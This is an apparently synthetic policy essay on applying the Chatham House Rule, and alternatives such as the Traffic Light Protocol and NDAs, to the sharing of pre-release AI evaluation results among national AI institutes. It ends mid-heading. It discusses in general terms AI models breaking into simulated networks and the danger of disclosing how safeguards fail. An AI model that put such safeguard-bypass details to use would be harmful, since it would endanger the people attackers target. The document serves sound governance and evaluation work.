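# The Chatham House Rule and the sharing of pre-deployment AI test results between national institutes

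## National AI institutes, their network, and what a pre-release test result contains

Under the Chatham House Rule (the Rule), people who attend a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. A few governments test advanced AI models before companies release them. Their findings could matter to other governments, whose citizens may be using the same models within weeks, but could also cause harm if misused. Whether the Rule or a similar practice could govern the sharing of these findings depends first on who the testers are and what they would share.

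### Who tests, and why so few test early

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US standards and measurement agency. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the first institutes were part of government, had technical staff and focused on safety, and they generally lack direct regulatory power, though this varies by jurisdiction.

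That lack of power limits what institutes can test. If a model's developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, any institute with enough computers can download the model and test it. An unreleased model stays on its developer's machines. To run a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, an institute that cannot demand access must therefore persuade the developer to grant it.

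The British and American institutes have more direct access to information than their counterparts because they work in the same jurisdictions as frontier AI companies (Thurnherr, 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*). The British institute also has unusual capacity and experience. Thurnherr warns that a company that is not legally required to share information can stop doing so if an institute handles its secrets carelessly.

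Expertise is the other constraint. When the US government launched a taskforce on AI and national security in November 2024, it put the US institute in charge and drew members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, among others. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security among the fields the taskforce was to test. Without such partners, an institute might be unable to judge some results even if it had the model. Location does not decide everything, because most leading developers are American, and Britain's access to US models came into dispute in 2026.

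### The Network

Institutes would share test results through a network of ten members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. The idea for the network came from the Seoul Statement. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS just before that meeting, notes that the Statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for collaboration and only suggested some, including the exchange of relevant information.

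The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* went only a little further. Members plan to work towards common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". The clause covers pre-deployment results, since these come from domestic evaluations, but it creates no duty to share them. It also leaves open what counts as appropriate, who decides, and what a recipient may do with a result.

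*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed that members identify the kinds of information they should share and build mechanisms for sharing it. It also proposed tiers of membership, in which associate members would see only selected resources. The Network's public documents list ten members and no tiers, so anything shared with the whole Network goes to an institute with years of frontier testing experience and to others with far less.

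In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name change reflected evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the emphasis moved to the science of measurement.

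The network's members do not all describe its purpose the same way. The British announcement mentions trust and bringing nations together. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there. These aims are compatible, but an institute deciding whether to share a sensitive result would want to know which of them the recipient has in mind.

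The Network has not yet settled what information evaluators should share and what they should not. Early in 2026, its members agreed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. They left the question of what to share open because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

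The Canadian institute then took up the question in a paper that AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold items such as cyber datasets and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards. However, the paper is about what evaluators make public, and an institute might reasonably tell nine partners more or less than it tells the public.

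The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is a practical manual for third-party evaluators on choosing a benchmark, writing the evaluation code, drawing out a model's best performance and debugging the run. It covers automatically graded tests and excludes safeguard testing, tests of AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks) and the interpretation of results, which together include most of what makes a pre-release result sensitive.

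The Network appears to have published no confidentiality rule for its members, though they may have private agreements with one another, in pairs or as a group. Thurnherr's unofficial proposal comes closest to sorting information by sensitivity. Under it, evaluation standards and institutional lessons are "no brainers" to share, and results of pre-deployment evaluations are a "gray area" after the model's release. Before release, the proposal classes those results as "high trust" information, which the British and American institutes should not share with the Network by default but might share bilaterally with particular allies.

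### What the members have shared so far

The Network's three joint testing exercises show what its members are used to exchanging. For the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. On one benchmark, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their scores differed by more than five percentage points, although the model and questions were the same. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

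A score alone can mislead even an expert. An institute that wants its counterparts to understand a result also has to share some of the method, which may be the part it most wants to keep confidential.

The second exercise, whose results the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), again both open-weight. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of its multilingual tests. For the cybersecurity part, France supplied an internal benchmark and the UK ran it, so members have shared non-public test material with one another. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) cautions against reading the results as a sign that either system was unsafe or fit for release.

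In the third exercise, which the Network published in July 2025, the members masked the models' names. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls them Model A to Model F but gives their results. On tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for example, Model A behaved safely in about 57% of cases in its best language and Model B in about 35%. Nine members took part. The list of participants does not include the United States, although the Australian Government records it as present at the Network's meeting that month. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role.

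All the models in the first two exercises had already been released. In the third, the two cybersecurity models were open-source. Two others had closed weights, and outsiders can't check whether they had been released because their names are secret. But in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cite the developers' own statements about which languages the models support, which suggests the models were already on the market. They also write that test results and capabilities were not the primary focus. On the public record, the members have exchanged code, logs, translations and test sets, all for models that were, or very probably were, already available. There is no public case of one institute using the Network to pass on what it had learned about a model before release.

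### The parts of a finding

From here on, a finding means what an institute learns from a pre-deployment evaluation. It has at least six parts: the model's identity, the timing of its release, the scores, the test method, any weakness in the safeguards, and the evaluator's judgment of what the results mean. The parts differ in whom a leak would hurt and how long the danger lasts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, covers three OpenAI models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI built it with stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and did not deliberately plant a way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra was already in public use when the report came out, so the report shows what a finding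 looks like once secrecy has ended.

The first item in a test result is the model's identity. AISI named the models it tested. If the name leaked before launch, it would reveal that the model exists and that a government has been testing it. This would harm the developer by giving its rivals early notice, though how much depends on what the developer has already announced. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, had done well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can meet the company's definition of that level by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. After that disclosure, a leak of the name would have done OpenAI little harm.

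The release date is commercially sensitive in a similar way, because competitors can reschedule their own launches around it. It is also one of the most useful things a defender could know, because it determines how much time is left to prepare.

Test scores make it easy to compare models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Earlier in the year, the institute had given results on an easier range in the same form. A news article, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, compared the new version of Anthropic's model with its predecessor and a rival from OpenAI, both of which had managed 3 of 10. If a figure like that leaked before release, the developer would be publicly ranked against its rivals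 without having had a chance to respond. Thurnherr adds that results can also do slower harm by pointing competitors or malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

A leaked test method harms the institute first. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy range. If the details of a test leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores become much less meaningful. The Network's own guide recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private for this reason. A leak can also harm the public, because the techniques evaluators use to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities would also work for someone who wants to use those capabilities. AISI therefore described the range publicly in general terms. *Cyber Testing of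 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) calls it an enterprise network that had undergone threat modelling and a security design review, which tells readers how seriously to take the result but gives little help in rebuilding the test.

Disclosing a weakness in a model's safeguards could put outsiders at risk, because an attacker could use the model to harm them. The danger depends on how much detail is disclosed. OpenAI published that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures show how often the safeguards hold, but not which attempts get past them. An exact account of a failure would be dangerous from the moment it leaked until the developer fixed the fault, and for longer if other models share it. The Zero Energy tests ran with the cyber safeguards disabled and so measured no such weakness, which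 probably made the report easier to publish.

The last part of a test result is the institute's judgment. AISI concluded that its results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Officials act on this part. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The judgment is also the part most distorted by the loss of its context. The simulated network had no security team watching it, and a setup error had given the model a head start. Readers of the published report can weigh those caveats. If a provisional judgment leaks, people can easily take it as final. That harms the developer, who may have been about to fix the problem, and the institute, which may have been about to change its mind, as Singapore's did over its mathematics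 score.

The risks from a leak also last for different lengths of time. A model's name and launch date are secret only until launch day, while a test method stays sensitive for as long as the institute plans to reuse it. A leak of any part of the result does the institute further harm if the developer then trusts it less with the next model.

### The example finding

The following case is hypothetical, and it is deliberately ordinary.

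In this example, Institute A has access to model M, which developer D will release in three weeks. With M's safeguards switched off, A finds that the model completes an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 runs, at a median cost of $170. A also finds that one of M's safeguards fails. A wants to tell its nine counterparts in the Network.

It contains two results. The score with safeguards off measures what M is able to do, and the failed safeguard bears on whether an ordinary user can get access to that ability. Either result might be tolerable alone, because sound safeguards make a capable model manageable and a broken safeguard hardly matters on a weak one. A government would worry about the two together, which is a reason for A to send both. The second result is the one that could harm the public if it leaked.

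The score is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. By Wilson's method, a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for M's true success rate runs from about 49% to about 94%, so M might succeed half the time or nearly always. A counterpart would want to know which, and would have other questions about the method, such as how well the simulated network was defended and whether anything in the setup helped the model. The cost is easier to interpret, since $170 would deter hardly anyone with a motive.

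Three weeks gives the nine time to warn their own cyber agencies or ask D whether it plans to repair the safeguard before launch. Those with enough staff could prepare tests in their own languages for the day of release. Unless D has given M to another institute, none of the nine can rerun A's test before release, so they would have to trust the result or ask A for its logs.

The nine also differ in their power over D. Most have none, but the EU's member is the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under European law. Sharing a finding with it as a courtesy between scientists therefore also means sharing it with a regulator that has responsibilities towards D.

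## What the Chatham House Rule says and why people use it

An institute that wants to tell its counterparts about an unreleased model needs terms for the conversation, and the Chatham House Rule is a familiar choice for sensitive meetings. Chatham House, the London think tank formally named the Royal Institute of International Affairs, publishes the definitive English text, which is one sentence long, and invites groups in any sector to use it.

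### The text

The Rule applies only when someone invokes it for "a meeting, or part thereof", so an organiser can invoke it for one agenda item and leave the rest of the day on the record. Because the Rule is written for meetings, people who wanted it to cover an emailed report or a shared folder of test logs would have to agree to extend it.

Participants are then "free to use the information received". The sentence sets no limit on purpose, audience or time.

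Under the Rule, "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)" may be revealed, nor that of "any other participant". The ban on affiliations matters a good deal for institutes, because saying "Someone from the Japanese institute told us" would break the Rule just as naming the person would. The Rule also covers people who did not speak. Their presence may itself be sensitive, and a list of attendees would help an outsider guess who spoke.

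The Rule provides non-attribution, which means that listeners may repeat what was said but may not reveal who said it. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the Washington research organisation Resources for the Future, describes the people at such an event as confidential, "but not what they said". Suppose an official from Institute A reads out model M's score at a Network meeting under the Rule. A listener could later repeat that M completes the attack in 8 of 10 runs, but could not reveal that A had measured this or attended the meeting.

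### Changes since 1927

Chatham House adopted the Rule in 1927 and revised its wording in 1992 and 2002, although its *Our history* prints today's sentence beside the date 1927. The 1992 version appears in a printout of Chatham House's web page that the regional council in Wellington, New Zealand, attached to one of its reports in 2001. That version also barred participants from revealing "that the information was received at a meeting of the Institute". The same page described meetings under the Rule as "strictly private".

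Under the 1992 text, a participant could repeat what she had heard but could not say where it came from. She could not even write that a speaker at a Chatham House meeting had said it. Her readers therefore could not judge how well placed the source was, and they also had no starting point for identifying the source.

The 2002 revision removed that condition. People can now name the meeting, its host, its date and its subject, which makes what they repeat more credible and allows a host to publish a summary under the event's own title. But naming the meeting also makes the speaker easier to identify, because it narrows the possibilities to the people who were there. The Network has only ten members and their names are public, so speakers at its meetings would have very little anonymity.

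Some organisations still display older wording of the Rule. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, gives a version with two conditions, one of which bars people from divulging "that the information was received at that meeting". Two officials could therefore agree to the Rule in good faith but understand their duties differently.

### Guidance and sanctions

Partly for that reason, Chatham House's *Code of conduct* advises against assuming that everyone understands the Rule. It recommends that organisers read the Rule out in full or send it in advance, say at the outset whether it covers all or part of the meeting, and record the agreement in writing.

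According to the code, the Rule suits meetings where people "may otherwise feel constrained in providing views", for instance because others see them as loyal to a government, a party or an employer. Routine business meetings are very unlikely to need it. Chatham House holds most of its events on the record and uses the Rule at only a small proportion of them. Where the Rule is not strict enough, Chatham House may hold an event off the record, which it defines as meaning that nobody may publish the information.

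Attendance lists and social media cause the most practical confusion. According to *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean*, from the British Institute of Directors (IoD), the list of attendees may go only to the people attending. Participants may post what they heard on social media as long as they identify no one. The IoD adds that many people wrongly think the Rule forbids sharing anything from the meeting.

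Some hosts add precautions that the Rule does not require. RFF limits how widely it emails speaker lists and agendas to prevent forwarding. It makes recordings only to help its note-takers, leaves names and affiliations out of the notes, and gives the notes only to participants who ask. An institute worried about leaks would probably find these precautions more useful than the Rule itself, because they limit who has documents that could be leaked.

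Sanctions for breaking the Rule exist mainly within Chatham House. In the members' code that took effect in September 2024, Chatham House (2024) undertook to discipline any member or guest who breaks the Rule, up to exclusion from future events. The current code allows it to end a membership immediately in serious cases and to turn non-members away in future. At least two senior managers review a complaint, normally within two weeks, and a member who loses membership has 21 working days to appeal. Chatham House accepts no responsibility for breaches at events hosted by other organisations. It wrote on its 2001 page that the Rule depends at such events on "being seen as morally binding" unless the host has its own sanctions. A Network member that broke the Rule would have no Chatham House membership to lose, but the other nine members could stop trusting it and sharing information with it,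 which might be enough of a deterrent.

### Use in AI governance

People who work on AI institutes already meet under the Rule. In September 2024 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosted a session at which academics and civil society groups advised the US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, before the Network's first meeting. The host's summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), reports opinions without saying who held them. "One participant", for example, said that safety is not a property of a model but of how the model interacts with people and its surroundings. Others worried that the institute's evaluations would suffer because developers reveal so little about how they build and test their models.

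The summary ends with a list of 15 participating organisations, from the Ada Lovelace Institute to the University of Illinois, and names the two moderators. On a literal reading, the Rule forbids revealing participants' affiliations, so the host presumably had their agreement. Readers can see from the list that the advice came from serious people, but the list also makes it easier to work out who said what. No great harm could follow, because the participants were giving general advice about evaluation. The summary mentions that governments would have to decide "if and how to share results with one another", but it contains no results.

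The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a small expert workshop under the Rule in the same year. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises attendees' suggestions for what institutes might do, including evaluating models, developing standards and coordinating outside testers. The topics included handling classified material and sharing information. Here too, as far as the memo shows, attendees discussed sharing but did not share any findings.

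In *International AI safety dialogues*, written for IAPS, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend that meetings between American and Chinese experts keep confidential who said what, because a Chatham House rule "might make it easier for participants to speak freely". They are less sure about hiding who attends. Secrecy would make it easier for some people to come but could make the event less credible, so they suggest that organisers might announce only some of the names.

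Guest and colleagues treat the leaking of technical knowledge as a separate problem. A participant might accidentally reveal an insight that helps others build more powerful systems, and non-attribution does not prevent this. They recommend setting guidelines against sharing technical specifics, inviting people who are likely to follow them, and keeping the conversation on concepts. This advice is harder to follow for an institute with a finding about an unreleased model, because it is there to share technical specifics. Guest and colleagues were also writing about participants who do not officially represent their governments, whereas the Network's members do.

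### The argument from candour

The usual case for the Rule is that it makes people more candid. The reasoning has three premises:

1. People at a meeting fear what will follow if outsiders learn that they said a particular thing.
2. That fear keeps them from saying things that would be useful to the others.
3. A promise of non-attribution removes the fear, or enough of it to change what they say.

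If all three hold, a meeting under the Rule will produce useful statements that a meeting on the record would not. Chatham House made much the same case on its 2001 page, saying that the Rule lets people speak as individuals and voice views their organisations may not share, without worrying about their reputations. RFF adds that groups learn candid information faster this way, especially if they are about to take a position far from everyone else's.

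Supporters of the argument must also assume, though they rarely say so, that candour improves the quality of what people say at least as much as anonymity lowers it. Someone who will never have to answer for a remark may prepare less carefully or exaggerate.

The idea that people speak more candidly in private is older than the Rule. Meade and Stasavage cite James Madison's view that delegates to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 would have been more reluctant to give their true opinions in public. They also quote Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who told Congress in 1993 that his colleagues could not work well if their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" were soon to become public. Greenspan was arguing against a disclosure he did not want, so his testimony alone is weak evidence. But the disclosure went ahead, which let researchers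 test his prediction.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its nineteen members, seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks, all speak at its meetings, but only twelve vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had been kept in the archives. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can now compare what members said when they thought no outsider would ever know with what they said afterwards.

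Meade and Stasavage coded whether each speaker at meetings between 1989 and 1997 agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed (*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, 2008). Speakers were less likely to disagree with him aloud after 1993, even after the researchers allowed for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the paper (2004) reports the same pattern for opinions on the committee's "bias", its signal about the likely direction of future policy.

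They checked this result against members' votes. The committee had always published these, so releasing the transcripts should not have changed voting, and it did not. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour. Lähner (2014), in *Inconsistent voting behavior in the FOMC*, found a significant effect of the 1993 change on such switches in data up to 2008.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted how often members disagreed in the same years. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (Her original figures for voiced disagreement were far higher, at 28% and 34%.) Some members evidently said things in discussion that they would not put on the public record.

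Fear for one's reputation is only one possible reason for that gap. Meade suggests that members may have let small disagreements pass, wanted to support the chairman who had to defend the decision before Congress, or spoken up mainly to influence later meetings. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front largely to the chair's power inside it. The Rule's non-attribution protects a speaker only from people outside the room, and Greenspan heard every objection himself, both before and after 1993. The Rule would likewise not help a junior institute that hesitates to contradict a senior one at a Network meeting.

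Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs of publishing the transcripts. They expected that members might conform, to avoid being the only one who turned out to be wrong, but might also prepare better, because outsiders would eventually judge their work. Both effects should be strongest among newcomers, whose reputations are least settled, so the researchers used software to count words and identify topics in the transcripts, and compared how newcomers and veterans changed. Their main sample was the nineteen members serving when the news broke.

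They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members come to the discussion of the economy with prepared material. In the discussion of policy they have to react to the chairman's proposal, and there the change was large:

| In the policy discussion, after 1993 | Average change per member | Newcomers' change relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +29.9% | +17.3% (not significant) |
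| Separate statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |

People spoke at greater length and interrupted each other less, which suggests that they were reading from scripts. Newcomers withdrew from the back-and-forth more than veterans did and kept to fewer topics. The researchers estimate that newcomers also became 3.5% more likely, relative to veterans, not to voice dissent. These findings support Greenspan's prediction. The average changes should be treated with some caution because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have cut small interjections. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is more reliable because the editing presumably affected both groups.

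In the discussion of the economy, though, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. They also became more influential, as what they talked about became a better predictor of what their colleagues discussed later in the same meeting, by about 2% to 7% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. The results for influence on the next meeting were stronger. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. When they used Meade and Stasavage's simpler measure of dissent in their own comparison of newcomers and veterans, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

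The most recent study gives stronger support for openness. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement after 1993. The rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among the Washington governors, from an average of 29%, and by about four points among the regional presidents. But they also built a model of how members decide and used it to estimate how often each recommendation was right for the state of the economy. They estimated that publicity gave the better chance of a correct recommendation in recessions and over the whole period, although secrecy did better in booms.

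They argue that members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates, and that the benefit of this outweighed the harm from conformity. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that every recommendation is either "hawkish" or "dovish" and that one of the two is correct. Even so, the finding is a problem for the argument from candour, because some of what people say only in private may be prejudice, and a meeting can be better off without it.

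The Federal Reserve studies support the first two premises quite well. People do hold back when they expect outsiders to learn what they said, even if that happens five years later. The studies offer much less support for the assumption that more candour leads to better decisions.

None of them tests the Rule itself. The committee's practice before 1993 did resemble it, because the Federal Reserve published short accounts of each meeting that did not attribute remarks to anyone. But everyone knew who sat on the committee, and members were not free to repeat what they had heard. The 1993 change also revealed both the speakers' names and their exact words, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the names. A direct test would randomly assign similar meetings to be held under the Rule or on the record, then compare what people said. The research that Iaryczower and colleagues review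 includes no such experiment. The premise that a promise of non-attribution removes the fear therefore rests on the experience of meeting organisers, who tend to like the Rule.

### Opinions and measurements

All of this evidence concerns opinions about what to do. A finding from a pre-deployment evaluation is only partly such an opinion, and the argument from candour applies much better to some parts of it than to others.

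In the example, the official who reports that M succeeded in 8 of 10 runs is sharing Institute A's result, not a personal view that her employer might disown, and she can report it only because the institute lets her. If A hesitates, it is probably because developer D might refuse it access to the next model, or because the number might do damage if it got out. Leaving A's name off the number does little about either worry, because D knows which institutes it gave the model to, and a harmful fact is just as harmful without a name on it. This is even clearer for the failed safeguard, since an attacker would want to know how it fails and would not care who discovered it.

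The Rule's premises do fit the official's frank view of what the score means. She may think that ten runs were too few, or that something in the setup made the model look better than it is. She may doubt that D will repair the safeguard before launch, whatever it has promised, or believe that her own minister isn't taking the matter seriously enough. Her counterparts would find any of these remarks useful, perhaps more useful than the score, but she would have good reason not to want them in a newspaper beside her name. She also fits Chatham House's own description of the people the Rule is meant to help.

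Fear does not always stop institutes from making such admissions. After the Network's first joint exercise, the three institutes involved explained their conflicting scores publicly and under their own names. But no developer's launch depended on the results, so the institutes risked little by doing so.

Attribution is also more useful for measurements than for tentative judgments. When newcomers at the Federal Reserve knew that their words would be attributed to them, they brought more data. Ideally, an institute reporting a measurement would do the same. If its name stays on the score, it has a reason to check the score first, and its counterparts know whom to ask about the method. But an institute sharing a tentative judgment is more likely to respond to the same pressure with a prepared statement.

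The Rule can apply to part of a meeting, so the Network could share the score and the safeguard failure under stricter terms, with A's name attached, and invoke the Rule only for the discussion of what they mean.

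## How the Rule differs from other ways of keeping information confidential

If Institute A wants stricter terms than the Rule for its score and the failed safeguard, it can borrow them from journalism, diplomacy, contract law, computer security or intelligence work. These practices protect different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable. They differ in whether a recipient may name the source, repeat the content in public, pass it on privately to someone who did not receive it from the source (onward sharing), or use it for any purpose she likes. They also differ in what happens if she breaks the terms. Under the Rule, she may do all of these things except name the source, and if she breaks it, she mainly loses other people's trust.

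### Off the record and on background

The rulebook of the American news agency Associated Press (AP), *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), defines off-the-record information as information that "cannot be used for publication". This definition bars only publication, so an AP reporter may still try to get someone else to say the same thing on the record. The US State Department sets a stricter condition for journalists who interview its officials, under which off-the-record information is "meant only for the education of the reporter".

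A reporter may publish information given on background, on conditions negotiated with the source. The source usually withholds her name but accepts a description of her position. At the State Department, the official chooses between "State Department official" and "Administration official". Many people call this arrangement "not for attribution", which makes it sound like the Rule, but the Rule also hides the speaker's affiliation. Someone who heard A's official speak under the Rule could not attribute the remark to "an official at a national AI institute", as a reporter who had spoken to the official on background could.

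Deep background is closer to the Rule. AP's version allows a reporter to use the information without attributing it to anyone. The State Department's version is contradictory because it suggests presenting the information with phrases such as "it has been learned" but then forbids any use of it in the story. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes nearly identical ground rules without that prohibition.

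Such confusion is common. Oxford University Press' *Levels of Attribution*, a guide for journalism students, warns that some people say "off the record" when they mean "on background". The Moscow Times' headline *Oops, McFaul Outed in Government Transcript of Off-the-Record Call* makes the same mistake. The call was a State Department briefing held on background; an off-the-record call should have had no public transcript. The department published the transcript with the speakers masked as "Senior State Department Official One" and so on, but according to the article, it still exposed one of them, the diplomat Michael McFaul.

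AP accepts anonymous sources only for information, not for opinion or speculation, whereas the Rule works best for opinions. The two positions are compatible because people at a meeting under the Rule can see who is speaking and judge the opinion accordingly, while AP's readers don't know who the source is. AP's objection does apply once a participant repeats an opinion outside the room without naming the speaker.

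The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has its own non-attribution rule, which differs from Chatham House's in what it lets officials report to colleagues. The Council's *Rules, Guidelines, and Practices* encourages participants to use what they learn but forbids them to attribute statements in the media or a public forum. A government official may still write a memo telling colleagues and superiors what she learned and from whom, as long as its circulation is limited. The Chatham House Rule's text makes no such exception. Read literally, it would stop an official at a counterpart institute from telling her own director that the score came from A. The Council's *By-Laws* allow the board to suspend or expel a member who breaks the non-attribution rule.

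### Closed sessions, Track II and contracts

A closed diplomatic session excludes the press and the public, and the governments present agree what to announce afterwards, if anything. Delegates still tell their own ministries who said what, because reporting back is much of their job. The session therefore shields the governments as a group from outsiders, but gives an individual speaker little protection from her counterparts' superiors. There is no standard text for such sessions, so the details depend on the body that is meeting. If a government leaks, the others will probably protest and speak less frankly next time.

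Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings, typically of academics, retired officials and other experts, on matters that governments find hard to discuss formally. Diplomats call them Track 1.5 when serving officials join in a private capacity. Both terms describe who takes part and in what capacity; the organiser chooses the confidentiality rule separately. Many organisers choose the Chatham House Rule, as does the Bilderberg Meeting, an unofficial conference of 120 to 150 European and North American politicians, executives and academics.

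Track II (unofficial) talks offer deniability as well as non-attribution, because participants do not speak for their governments and so cannot commit them to anything. The Network cannot easily get the same deniability for its findings, because a test score belongs to the institute and not to the official who reports it.

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which a recipient promises to keep specified information secret. It usually also states who may see the information, for what purpose and for how long, so the parties can answer the five questions however they like. A court can award damages for a breach or order the recipient to stop. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a non-disclosure agreement for certain requests for access to classified information, and the agreement must include a clause on review before publication. The drawback for a network is having to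 negotiate the contracts. Ten members would need 45 if each pair signed its own, although a single agreement among all ten could serve the same purpose.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Computer-security teams needed something quicker, because a warning about an attack loses its value if lawyers have to discuss it first. In 1999 a British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, created the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022, according to SecurityWeek. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard.

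FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

- **TLP:RED** limits the information to the individuals who received it. At a meeting, that means the people present, who may not tell even their own colleagues.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** lets recipients share within their own organisation, with people who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** extends this to the organisation's clients, meaning those to whom it provides cybersecurity services, again if they need to know.
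- **TLP:GREEN** lets recipients share throughout their community but not through any channel open to the public. If the source has not defined the community, recipients should take it to be the cybersecurity and defence community.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source, who may also add restrictions. The labels do not hide the source's identity. FIRST calls TLP "distinct from the Chatham House Rule" and lets people use the two together.

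Like the Rule, TLP relies on trust. The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that TLP "is not legally binding", in a notice reproduced by Vulners. Groups that use it can add their own sanctions. REN-ISAC (2023), a body through which universities and research institutions exchange security warnings, may respond to a breach with anything from counselling to loss of membership.

REN-ISAC's policy also deals with problems that the labels alone leave open. Members must treat anything unlabelled as TLP:AMBER, or as RED on one mailing list, so a forgotten label does not make the information public. They may pass on AMBER material only for a specific protective action, not for general awareness. The policy also describes a sender splitting a message in two, marking the technical warning signs AMBER so that colleagues can act on them, and the rest RED. A could divide its finding in the same way.

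### Non-attribution as a separate setting

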